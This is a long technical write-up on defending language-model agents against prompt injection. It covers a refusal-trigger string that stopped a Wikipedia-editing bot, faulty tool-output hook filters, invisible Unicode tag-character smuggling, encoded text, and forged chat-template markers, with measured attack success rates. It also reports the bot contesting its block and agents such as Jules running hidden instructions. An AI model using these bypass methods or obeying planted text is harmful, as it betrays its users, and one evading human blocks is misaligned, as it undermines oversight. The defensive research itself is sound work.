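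Meanwhile another editor had blocked the account. Less than a week later that editor asked on the talk page what the agent had been for, and Tom answered at length. Somebody posted the string again, but this time Tom carried on and filed a complaint about the editor's conduct. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) said on 12 March that the string "doesn't affect my responses". That may have been true by then, but Claude itself had not become immune. According to The Wikipedian, an editor found from the code changes on GitHub that the operator had altered the software between the two attempts. An administrator then removed the account's access to its own talk page, a measure that works regardless of what the model reads.

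Most of the technical detail comes from Tom's own posts, and some Wikipedia editors doubted that Tom was really a bot. The Wikipedian also identifies the software as OpenClaw, but Tom identifies it as NanoClaw and submitted the filter to that project.

### How a hook on tool results works

Tom's filter was a hook, a function that the harness calls at a fixed point in the agent loop. NanoClaw uses Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents that shares its hooks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's guide, each hook consists of a function and a configuration, which names the event that causes the function to run and, optionally, the tools it applies to. A PreToolUse hook runs before the tool does, so it can block or change the request. A PostToolUse hook runs after the tool has succeeded and before the model receives the result.

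In the summarise-and-email job, once the tool has fetched the page, the SDK passes the hook the tool's name, input and result. The hook returns a data structure, which the SDK checks for certain named fields. If the SDK finds none, it passes the result to the model unchanged. Hooks that only keep a log can therefore return nothing.

A filter has to replace the tool's result, because blocking it doesn't keep the refusal string from Claude. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that when a PostToolUse hook returns the decision "block", the SDK adds the hook's reason next to the result, but Claude still sees the original output.

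### A filter whose output the software ignored

clawtom (2026), in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, submitted the filter to NanoClaw on 13 March. It ran after two of the SDK's built-in tools, WebFetch, which opens a page, and WebSearch. A tool result can contain lists and fields nested inside one another, so the filter went through every level and replaced each copy of the string it found.

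A reviewer called Dhebrank found that the hook had no effect. The filter cleaned the text, but it returned the clean version in a field called `tool_response` and the event name in a field called `hook_type`. The SDK reads these values from `updatedMCPToolOutput` and `hookEventName`, so it ignored the unfamiliar fields without warning and sent the original page to the model. Another hook in the same file already used the correct field name for the event.

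This kind of failure is hard to notice because the hook runs after each fetch, finds the string and replaces it without raising an error. If a developer had logged each replacement, the filter would have appeared to work.

Dhebrank also asked for tests of the cleaning function on inputs such as nested lists and empty values. Those tests are worth having, but they would probably have passed, because the mistake came later, when the hook returned its result to the SDK. To catch it, a developer has to check what the model receives. A simple test is to put a made-up word on a page, set the hook to replace it with another, and ask the agent which word is on the page. If the agent gives the original word, the hook isn't working. The test uses no trigger string, so it can't stop the agent.

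### The right field for the wrong tools

On 14 March clawtom corrected both field names and made the search case-insensitive. clawtom also imported one of the SDK's type definitions, which let a compiler check that code uses the right fields, and wrote that this would have caught the original mistake. It probably would not have, because the imported definition describes what the hook receives, and the mistake was in what the hook returned.

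The corrected hook probably still had no effect. According to Anthropic's reference, `updatedMCPToolOutput` replaces the output only of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. WebFetch and WebSearch are built in. A later field, `updatedToolOutput`, works for every tool. In its list of changes to Claude Code, Anthropic (2026) dates this field to 28 April and describes replacing output as "previously MCP-only". So for about six weeks after the correction, a hook had no documented way to change what WebFetch returned.

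| Version of the hook | Where it put the clean text | What the model received from WebFetch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | In a field the SDK did not recognise | The original text |
| 14 March | In a field for MCP tools only | Almost certainly the original text |
| Possible since 28 April | In `updatedToolOutput` | The clean text, if its structure is right |

Neither clawtom nor Dhebrank raised this in the review. It was easy to miss because the field existed, so a compiler would have accepted it. Anthropic's guide would not have helped either, because on 17 March its table of output fields listed none for replacing a tool's result.

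The guide did list a way to stop the agent after a hook runs, with a message explaining why. If Tom's hook had used it, the scheduled job would still have failed, but the operator would have known at once why, and that the history might need clearing.

Since April, one more field name change should be enough to make the filter work on the answers WebFetch returns. The replacement a hook returns for a built-in tool's output must also have the same structure as the original. Otherwise Claude Code ignores the replacement and uses the original, so the same failure can happen again. clawtom's filter should meet this condition because it changes the text without changing the structure around it. In November Anthropic also added an option for Agent SDK hooks that blocks an action when the hook's function fails, instead of letting it go ahead. That helps when a hook crashes, but clawtom's hook ran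 normally and returned an answer that the SDK ignored.

The proposal was still open on 15 March, labeled "Needs Review", and it is unclear what happened to it after that. By the end of May, Anthropic had disabled the string, and NanoClaw no longer needed the filter.

### What stopped the string the second time

In the proposal, clawtom wrote that somebody had put the string on the talk page and that the "sanitizer caught it". As evidence, clawtom cited an editor's remark on Wikipedia that the string had "stopped working". The claim that the sanitizer caught the string is hard to reconcile with Dhebrank's finding that the hook did nothing.

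The statement can't apply to the first attempt, which stopped Tom's sessions until the operator stepped in. It might apply to the second, but TomWikiAssist had already described the string as harmless on 12 March, a day before this version of the filter was submitted. An earlier version existed by 9 March, when clawtom mentioned having submitted one, and the operator may have been running it. If it had the same wrong field names, it had no effect, and even with the right names it could not have changed the output of a built-in web tool.

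The operator's change to the main session is a much better explanation. It replaced the string before the text entered the context and, according to clawtom, was separate from the hook. It also fits the code changes the Wikipedia editor found. Luck may also have played a part, since Aphyr's tests suggested that the page's formatting affected whether the string worked.

The editor's remark is good evidence that something stopped the string, but not that the hook did. When two filters cover the same text, a working one hides the other's failure. This can cause harm later, for example if a developer trusts the hook and deletes the replacement in the main session as redundant. Testing each filter with the other switched off would show whether it works.

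### Exact matching against an exact trigger

Dhebrank next objected that a filter that looks for an exact string is "trivially bypassed" by adding a space, changing the case of a letter or substituting a character that looks the same. This is a serious problem for a filter that looks for instructions in ordinary language, because a model can usually understand a misspelt instruction.

The objection matters much less for the refusal string, because an altered copy that gets past the filter must still trigger Anthropic's system to do harm. If that system also looks for the exact string, the altered copy is harmless. OpenClaw's filter relied on this when it disarmed the string by changing underscores to spaces.

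It is unclear whether the first version of the filter had a gap. Anthropic's system may have ignored case, for instance, in which case the filter would have missed some working copies of the string. It was therefore sensible for clawtom to make the filter ignore case on 14 March. The change had almost no downside, because harmless text is very unlikely to contain the string in any mixture of cases. Dhebrank also suggested approximate matching, which seems less worthwhile because it would make the filter more complicated and harder to test, and there is no evidence that an approximate copy of the string had any effect.

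Another objection was that attackers could read the string in NanoClaw's public code. They would have gained little, since the string was already public. The better reason to keep it out of the code is that a Claude agent might open the file containing it, as with OpenClaw's test file. Dhebrank proposed loading the string from a configuration file, and clawtom agreed but left the change for later. It would help only if agents had no reason to open the configuration file.

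Dhebrank's criticism does apply to the proposal's description, which referred to prompt injection in general and included the claim that a filter on tool output "removes this attack surface". The filter targeted only one string, so a web page containing an instruction for the agent to forward its user's email would have passed through unchanged, even if the hook had worked.

### The tools it left out

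clawtom listed the kinds of content that could carry the string: web pages, talk pages, the README files that describe projects on GitHub, and responses from APIs. The hook covered only WebFetch and WebSearch. An agent can also download a page or query an API with Bash, the tool that runs commands, and it can open a downloaded file with Read. The hook ran after neither. It also left out MCP tools, such as one that controls a browser. These were the only tools whose output the corrected field could change.

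The hook may not have covered Tom's own talk page. WebFetch and WebSearch only read, so Tom must have used another tool to edit Wikipedia. If Tom also used that tool to read the talk page, the hook would not have run.

A hook that runs after WebFetch can't filter a page before a Claude model reads it. The agent gives WebFetch an address and a question, and the tool returns an answer instead of the page. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, a 2025 analysis of the tools' behaviour, found that a small Claude model inside the tool reads the page and writes that answer. If the page contained the refusal string, the small model would probably have refused, and the hook would have had nothing to clean. This is another reason to suspect that the string reached Tom's main model through a different tool.

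A developer can make the hook run after every tool by leaving out the tool names, but some text would still get past it. According to Anthropic, PostToolUse covers only tools that succeed. When a tool fails, a different event occurs, and a hook for that event can add a comment but can't change the error message. If a Claude Code user mentions a file with an @ sign, the software normally inserts the file's contents into the prompt without calling a tool, so no tool hook runs. Replacing a result also changes only what Claude sees. Monitoring records keep the original, so the string could reach an agent that later reads them.

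### Fetching in a separate process

clawtom also suggested fetching pages in a separate process, meaning a running program that can crash without taking others down with it. If the fetching process dies on the string, the process that does the reasoning never sees the page. Another agent had mentioned using this arrangement on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Separation alone does not achieve this. The string does not affect a program that only downloads pages, so the program would fetch the talk page and pass it on with the string intact.

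The separate program could, however, remove the string before passing the page to the agent. The developer controls this program's code, so the filter doesn't depend on which fields the SDK accepts from a hook. A developer could have built the program in March as an MCP tool and blocked WebFetch, and the agent would then have received the rest of the page. The developer would also have had to do the same for Bash, or the agent could still have used it to download the page directly.

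Alternatively, a Claude model in the separate process could read the page and return a summary. If the page contained the string, that model would refuse, the harness would report that the page could not be read, and the main agent would carry on with its other work. The harness has to check for the refusal, or it may pass on an empty summary as if the page were blank. A model from another company would not react to the string and might copy it into the summary, which would then stop the main agent.

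This arrangement requires an extra model call for each page, and the agent doesn't see the contents of any page with the string. Wikipedia's editors could still have kept Tom from reading its talk page by posting the string there, but that would not have stopped the rest of Tom's scheduled work.

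## Invisible Unicode characters

The filters for OpenClaw and NanoClaw searched for a visible string. Text can also contain characters that most screens don't show, and some language models read one group of these as ordinary letters. An instruction written in that group can get past both a person checking the page and a filter searching for suspicious words. But these characters are among the easiest things to remove, because Unicode defines a fixed list of them and ordinary text rarely needs them.

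### A hidden copy of the alphabet

Unicode is a standard that gives each character a number, called a code point, so that computers treat text consistently. Programmers write a code point as "U+" and a number in base 16, so capital A is U+0041. The tag block is the range of 128 code points from U+E0000 to U+E007F. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) calls it "a ghost echo of the old ASCII character set". Most of its characters are counterparts of the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks.

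According to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*, Unicode created the block of tag characters so that software could label the language of a passage, then abandoned the idea. A few flag emoji still use the characters. Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs* quotes a Unicode rule that software without support for tags should display nothing in their place.

In January 2024 the security researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow instructions written in tag characters. Cisco, the networking company, attributes this to the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. It splits the hidden text into tag markers and the original letters, and the model attends only to the letters. Promptfoo attributes it to models having met tag characters in their training data. Both explanations may be right, but the tokenizer can't be the only factor. *Sneaking Invisible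 Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a coding model, SWE-1, that apparently detected the characters but could not yet interpret them as instructions.

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an email to someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox. The person sees a dull message, but the model may also read a hidden sentence telling it to delete the whole inbox. A filter that searches for the word "delete" misses this sentence because the hidden letters have different code points from ordinary ones.

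Spammers have used the same mismatch in reverse, to hide words from filters. In September 2026 Microsoft reported a phishing campaign that put tag characters inside words such as "funding". People saw the normal word, while email filters that searched for it found only fragments. At its height the campaign sent millions of messages each weekday, according to The Next Web. The trick didn't depend on an AI reading the emails, so the problem affects text filters in general.

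### FireTail's tests and Google's answer

In September 2025 the security company FireTail tested six assistants. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

The most worrying result in vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* involved Gemini's access to Google Calendar. An invitation's title appeared in the calendar as "Meeting", but Gemini read it out as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also make Gemini give a false organiser or a different meeting link. The victim did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read the event as soon as it was in the calendar.

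FireTail reported this to Google on 18 September, and Google replied that it would take no action. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), Google dismissed the report as social engineering (tricking a person into doing something) and left the responsibility with the user.

That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for the calendar, where the harm depends on somebody believing a false detail, but much weaker for an agent that acts by itself. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a test of Jules, Google's coding agent, in August 2025. The blogger hid instructions in a GitHub issue, which is a public request for a change to a program, and asked Jules to look at it. Without further action from the user, Jules drew up a plan, which the software approved automatically, then added the hidden function to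 the program and ran it.

Google had taken the problem more seriously when Embrace The Red first reported it in February 2024, accepting it as a valid bug. Gemini was worse at reading the characters then, so Google could reasonably have put off a fix. Gemini 2.5 read them much better in 2025, which made the flaw more dangerous by the time FireTail wrote about it.

Google says it defends its office products against planted instructions in other ways, by generating variants of new attacks, retraining its detectors on them and training Gemini to resist. These methods may well stop some hidden instructions, but they are meant for attacks that nobody can list in advance, and they catch only some of them. The tag block is a fixed set of characters, so a few lines of code can delete them all.

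### What has changed since

FireTail tested finished assistants, but a developer who builds an agent usually sends text straight to the model through an API. That text may not get the clean-up that the model provider's app performs.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) gave five models 30 trivia questions, each with a visible correct answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters every time when it had a tool for running code and the developer's prompt mentioned the hidden characters. So Claude could read the characters, even though FireTail had found that the Claude app removed them. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini, followed instructions in tag characters in about 0.1% of cases.

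Opus 4's 100% rate was measured with help, so it is a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed. An attacker who can only plant a web page would normally face a model that has neither a code tool nor a hint about hidden text, or one that has only the tool. No model followed the invisible instruction more than 1.1% of the time in the first case, and rates ranged from 0% to 11% in the second. GPT-5.2 was vulnerable to a different set of invisible characters, following about 70% of the instructions written in them when it had the tool and a hint. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

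Coding agents are a harder case because they read many files and can usually run code. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* (February 2026) examined skills, the instruction files that users download to give an agent new abilities. The blogger added invisible text to a real skill published by OpenAI, and Claude Code followed it. In a retest on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. The blogger could not tell whether Anthropic intended this as a lasting fix. Around the same time, skills on claude.ai had no such protection.

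| Product | FireTail's result, September 2025 | Later evidence on tag characters |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removed them | Two OpenAI models almost never followed them through the API (March 2026) |
| Copilot | Removed them | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's separate coding product, followed them when it used a Claude 4.5 model (February 2026) |
| Claude | Removed them | Claude Code detected them, but skills on claude.ai were unprotected (February 2026) |
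| Gemini | **Let them through** | Gemini 3 was "exceptional" at reading them, with no fix in the model or API (November 2025) |
| Grok | **Let them through** | Still among the models known to follow them (February 2026) |
| DeepSeek | **Let them through** | No later result known |

The entry for Gemini comes from Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, which tested Google's newly released code editor. Hidden instructions worked both in source files and in a ticket that the agent fetched with a tool. Any of the companies may have changed its product since these dates without announcing it.

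The Copilot row shows that a safe product may not stay safe. GitHub Copilot lets users choose between models, and switching models can bring back a weakness that the previous one did not have. The maker of the harness can prevent this. For example, Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed the problem in its coding agent Amp.

### Removing the whole block, more than once

AWS recommends that developers delete every character in the tag block before the text goes to the model. It first examines a piece of Java code that people often suggest online for this job. The code goes through the text once and drops the tag characters it finds. (It also spares the first and last code points in the block, a slip that AWS's own version corrects.)

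A single pass is not always enough, because of how Java stores text. Java uses 16-bit units, each of which can hold only 65,536 values. Unicode has many more characters than that, so Java stores each of the later ones, including tag characters and most emoji, as two units. These two units are called a surrogate pair, and neither is a character by itself.

Deleting a pair can join two stray halves on either side of it into a new pair. Similarly, if a filter deletes "ab" once from "aabb", it removes the middle two letters and leaves the outer two, which form "ab" again. A second pass removes the new pair.

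AWS's code therefore repeats the deletion until a pass changes nothing, and it also deletes any stray halves. Python doesn't join halves, so one pass is enough there, but AWS still removes stray halves in Python because many models can rejoin two neighbouring ones. Removing them loses no valid text, since a stray half has no meaning on its own.

The Java sample has a flaw that AWS does not mention. When it looks for stray halves of surrogate pairs, it checks only the last 16 bits of each code point. Some rare Chinese characters end in the same bits as a half, so the code would delete them too. This follows from the code and would affect few people, but a developer who copies the sample should fix the check.

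Any filter that deletes text, including one that deletes a trigger string, can fail as in the "aabb" example, because the pieces on either side of the deleted text can join to form the same string again. Replacing the text with a placeholder avoids this by keeping the pieces apart. OpenClaw's filter did this when it replaced the refusal string's label with a harmless version.

A filter should also remove tag characters before it searches for words or strings. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that Microsoft advises companies to clean emails before checking them for known phishing phrases, and to do the same with text before it reaches an AI. If the filter searches first, it can miss "funding" because tag characters still split the word.

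An agent's input filter also has to clean tool results, tool descriptions and instruction files, because the GitHub issue, the ticket and the calendar invitation were not part of the user's message.

### Raising an alarm as well

Deleting the characters protects the model but does not alert anyone to the attack, so it makes sense to count them first. Cisco's detection rule raises an alarm at more than ten, since a useful instruction is longer than that. The emoji for England's flag contains six tag characters, so a single flag does not set off the alarm. A threshold like this would make a poor filter, though, because it lets shorter runs through.

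Scanning for invisible characters produces few false alarms that could hide a real one. Embrace The Red scanned two public collections of agent skills for invisible characters of all kinds and found mostly ordinary emoji, plus a few test files for security scanners.

The alarm has to check the original text. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that many applications log a prompt only after cleaning it, so the log holds no trace of the attack. Storing every original message would fix this but would also put passwords and private data in the log. The post suggests scanning the original in memory and logging only details such as the number and position of the tag characters.

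AWS also offers blocking through Bedrock Guardrails, its service for checking a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can describe tag characters as a forbidden topic, and the service then rejects the whole message instead of cleaning it. AWS tells developers to test this on their normal traffic first. Deletion seems better for most agents, because blocking could reject a long, useful web page over one Scottish flag emoji, which contains tag characters.

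A human reviewer will find it more useful to check what the agent plans to do than to look harder at the text, because the hidden characters don't appear on the screen. In the Jules test, the issue looked innocent, but the details of the plan listed the extra function and the step that would run it.

### What normalisation leaves in place

Unicode normalisation is not designed to remove invisible characters, though developers sometimes assume it will. It converts different encodings of the same character into one. The letter é, for example, can be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent, and normalisation settles on one of the two. The NFKC form also turns variants such as the wide Latin letters in East Asian text into plain ones. This gives a filter that searches for words fewer spellings to look for.

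NFKC normalization does not remove tag characters. A trackr.live post explains that NFKC replaces a character only where Unicode lists a plainer equivalent, and Unicode lists none for tags. The post was written largely with AI, but any programmer can check the claim with a line of code. A filter therefore has to delete tag characters by their code point range. Microsoft's advice to "strip or normalize" them could mislead a developer who takes "normalize" in its technical sense.

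NFKC also leaves unchanged any letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin one. It can change a text's meaning too, because it turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2. An agent summarising a page of physics would then receive "102" instead of "10²". A developer can avoid this by running the filter on a normalised copy and giving the model the original text with the tag characters removed.

### Flags, scripts and other invisible characters

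Deleting the tag block damages some legitimate text. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by hidden tag letters for the region and a closing tag. Without the tags, all three become the same black flag. AWS considers this a minor limitation, which is fair for most businesses, though an agent that summarises football results might be unable to tell which of these teams played.

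Only three flag sequences are common, so a developer who needs to preserve their meaning can have the harness first replace each with words such as "flag of England" and then delete every remaining tag character. This is safer than keeping any tag characters that follow a black flag, because that rule would also keep hidden instructions placed there.

The tag block contains only some of Unicode's invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 had no visible effect. Many of the 130 are probably tag characters, which Unicode classes as format characters. According to the paper, a character may be invisible in one program and visible in another, so no fixed list holds everywhere.

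In January 2026 FireTail published a follow-up, *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs*, about hiding text in an emoji using invisible characters from outside the tag block. The method worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. It is also weaker than the earlier method because Gemini detected the unusual characters but couldn't decode them until the visible part of the prompt explained how, and a person or a filter can find that explanation.

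A filter for the tag block would miss this hidden text, but deleting every invisible character would do far more harm than losing three flags. Graves points out that some Indian scripts need invisible joining characters and that many emoji use them too. Without them, an emoji of a family may split into separate people. For these characters, a developer has to look for suspicious patterns, such as long runs where normal text would have one or two, and accept that the filter will miss some hidden text and flag some legitimate text.

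### Encoded text

Visible text can also get past a filter if it is encoded. Base64, a common way of sending files through systems built for text, turns a sentence into what looks like random letters and digits, but many models can still read it. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes this as a gap between how content appears to automatic safeguards and how models interpret it. In one of its examples, a rule against discussing a company's shares might fail because the user encodes the company's name.

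AWS advises against decoding all input before checking it. There are many encodings, and an attacker can put one inside another. Decoding every combination takes computing time, and product codes and technical documents contain a lot of harmless text that looks encoded. No list of encodings can be complete, so the approach that works for tag characters does not work for them.

AWS lets encoded input through and checks the model's answer, which is normally in plain language even when the input is encoded. A second check blocks requests for the model to encode its answers, because encoded answers would get past the first check. Customers who want stricter rules can block all encoded text.

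Checking the wording of a model's answer suits a chatbot, where the danger lies in what the model writes, but it is less convincing for an agent. If hidden instructions make an agent forward an email, the request to the mail tool may contain nothing offensive and break no rule about forbidden topics. The request is harmful because the user never asked for it, which a check on wording cannot detect.

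An agent may also decode the hidden text itself. In *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, Arntz (2026) reports a case in which Grok's own code tool made hidden instructions readable after the guardrails had checked the page. A filter on the user's message or on fetched pages would run too early to catch this, because the readable version first appears in the code tool's output. A harness therefore has to check that output too, even though it seems to come from the agent's own work. The decoded text is an ordinary sentence, which the filter must still recognise as an attack.

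## Conversation markers inside tool results

An attacker can make a planted instruction look as if it came from someone the model obeys. A web page normally reaches the model as a tool result, which the model should treat as information. If the page contains a copy of the marker that ends a tool result and then a copy of the marker that opens a system message, the model may treat the next sentence as an order from the developer. Any openly published model has a short, known list of markers, which should help a filter catch them. Filtering is still complicated because the same characters can reach the model in two forms, and the server sets the form after the harness has sent the text.

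### One marker, two encodings

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, even when it seems to be holding a conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains how a chat template turns a list of messages into such a sequence, adding markers that show whether each message comes from the system, the user or the model. The template usually adds one more marker at the end, so that the model writes a reply instead of continuing the user's message. Different models use different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct uses markers for the start and end of a user's message, while Zephyr-7B uses a label for each speaker. Either model would perform much worse with the wrong markers.

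Many of these markers are reserved tokens. Before a tokenizer splits text into ordinary tokens, it looks for the strings on its list of markers and replaces each with a single number reserved for it. In Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. The tokenizer normally turns it into one reserved token, but it could also split the same characters into six ordinary tokens. Both versions convert back to the same text, so you can't tell from a log of the prompt which one the model received.

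Tokenizers usually produce the reserved token wherever its characters appear, including in the middle of a web page. The documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, explains why this is hard to fix after software has filled in the template. The result is one plain string, and nothing in it distinguishes the template's own markers from copies in a message. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who considered this equivalent to SQL injection. The comparison fits copied markers better than it fits orders in ordinary language, because software that tracks where each piece of text came from can separate real markers from copies with certainty.

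A copied marker can also break the server without misleading the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* describes a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. If a message contained the marker for an image but no actual image, vLLM could crash. Version 0.20.0 fixes the flaw.

### What imitating the template adds to an attack

Companies train models to rank system messages above the user's messages and to put tool results at the bottom. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested whether an attacker could get a planted instruction ranked higher by wrapping it in the model's own conversation markers. The study used two collections of test cases. In InjecAgent, the model reads one tool result containing a planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the model follows it. In AgentDojo, an agent works through whole tasks, in this case in banking, travel booking and Slack, and the attack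 succeeds if the agent reaches the attacker's goal.

Across six models with public chat templates, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 5.18% of the time on average when the injected text was plain and 32.05% when it imitated the template. On InjecAgent, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. It reached 52.33% with an invented multi-turn conversation in which the user seems to have already agreed to the attacker's request.

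The averages don't show how much the models differed. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain-text instruction but followed the one wrapped in an imitated template in 57.3% of cases. Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because its template has little more than a light separator between speakers. The attacks also disrupted the user's own work. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of AgentDojo tasks under the plain-text attack and 35.0% under the imitated template.

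These results don't show whether a copied marker works through its appearance or through the reserved token it becomes. If the reserved token is responsible, a defender could stop most of the attack by changing how the tokenizer handles tool results, without altering their text. That change would achieve little if the marker's appearance is enough.

### Same characters, different tokens

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song et al., September 2026) separated the two explanations. In its threat model, the attacker controls only the text of one tool result and can't change the system prompt, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server's settings. The defender runs an open model on their own server and so controls the tokenizer. An attack succeeds if the model's next reply includes a call to the attacker's tool.

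The forged text had the same structure in every case. It closed the tool result, opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and then reopened the user's turn. For each case, the researchers prepared four versions:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens, as they do by default.
- **Split:** the same markers reach the model as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers stay reserved, but the tokenizer cuts some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into more pieces than usual, until the total number of tokens equals that of the split version.
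- **Plain text:** the instruction has no template markers, only ordinary words such as "System" as labels.

The first three versions contain exactly the same characters. The matched version is there because splitting the markers does two things at once. It removes the reserved tokens, and it adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, which could change the model's behaviour by itself. Comparing split with matched cancels out the second effect. With ASR standing for attack success rate, Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as

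Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

The gap is how many percentage points the reserved tokens add to the attack's success rate. The researchers tested each model on 400 direct-harm cases from InjecAgent, in which the attacker wants the agent to do something damaging, and 400 data-stealing cases, in which the attacker wants the user's data.

| Model | Attack | Plain text (%) | Split (%) | Matched (%) | Reserved (%) | Identity gap (points) |
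|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | **58.2** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | **50.2** |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | **60.0** |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | **65.5** |
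| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | **58.6** |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | **39.3** |

In the direct-harm tests on Llama-3.1, attacks with reserved tokens succeeded in 98.2% of cases, or about 393 out of 400. Splitting the markers cut the rate to 39.7%, or about 159 cases. The extra length does not explain this drop, because adding tokens elsewhere barely changed the original rate (97.8%). The identity gap is the difference between 97.8% and 39.7%, or 58.2 points when only the final result is rounded.

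The plain-text attack succeeded in 51.6% of cases, more often than the version with split markers. On this model, the appearance of the markers therefore did not help the attacker, and the template's whole advantage came from the reserved tokens. The pattern is similar for Seed-OSS-36B. On GLM-4.5, the split markers worked better than plain text, but the reserved tokens still mattered much more.

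The gap was smaller but still present when agents had to finish whole tasks. On 409 AgentDojo cases, it was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B. In a separate set of banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the attack success rate against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%. The agent completed about as many of the user's own tasks with or without the splitting.

### Why Qwen3-8B differs

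Splitting the markers hardly protected Qwen3-8B, because the model could recognise a forged turn from its text. On direct harm, the attack scored 55 points higher with split markers than with plain text. Capitalising one letter in each split marker lowered the attack's score by 39 points, but changed it by less than ten points on every other model tested.

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. With the reasoning switched off, the split attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the attacks with reserved tokens became slightly more successful, widening the gap between the two from 8.1 to 49.8 points. The model acts directly on an instruction that comes with a reserved token, but without the token it apparently has to work out from the text that a new turn has begun, and it often does so in its reasoning.

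Zhan and colleagues think models learn this preference during the later stages of training, when reserved markers appear only where a real turn begins or ends. All three finished models they tested preferred the reserved marker, while none of the earlier versions they were trained from did. The researchers also replaced only the model's internal representation of the marker, which is a list of numbers learned in training. On Llama-3.1, substituting the representation of an unrelated reserved token kept the attack almost at full strength (96.1%), but substituting the average of the representations of the marker's ordinary pieces gave only 58.4%. This suggests that models treat reserved tokens in general as authoritative, even when the particular token is the wrong one. An attacker who can only send text could not make these substitutions.

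An earlier study by Deng and colleagues reported that splitting markers had no effect on Qwen3-8B. The probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. According to Zhan and colleagues, this probability was already so close to 100% in the chosen cases that it could hardly fall. In their own data, it again barely changed for Qwen3-8B but dropped by 40 points for Llama-3.1.

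A defender therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another model, or for the same model with different settings. For example, someone who tested split markers on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on would conclude that they have little effect.

### A standard option that misses the tool markers

The usual defence is `split_special_tokens`, an option in Hugging Face's software that makes the tokenizer encode markers as ordinary text. It is off by default. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* gives the example of a three-character marker for the start of a text, which becomes one token with the option off and three with it on.

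The option splits only tokens that the model's makers have declared "special". A tokenizer can also have tokens that its makers added without that label, and these stay whole even when the option is on. The markers around tool calls and tool results, including those that surround a stranger's web page, are often in the unlabelled group, so the option fails on them. One likely reason they are unlabelled is that software can skip special tokens when it converts the model's reply back to text, and a harness needs the tool call marker in that text to run the tool.

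Zhan and colleagues measured how often this happens in the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their criteria. They grouped models whose tokenizers behaved identically, which left 67 configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the 400 models, the option left between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers untouched. They counted a marker only if text in a message could produce its token in the finished prompt. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B had the problem, while Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models did not.

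Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, found much the same in a separate audit that month. With the default settings, they could forge a marker in all 256 tokenizers they tested, and with the option on, they still could in 56.6%. The share was 84.7% among Qwen's models and zero among those they tested from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The two audits' counts are not directly comparable, since one mainly counts configurations and the other counts models, but by either count roughly half of what people use is exposed.

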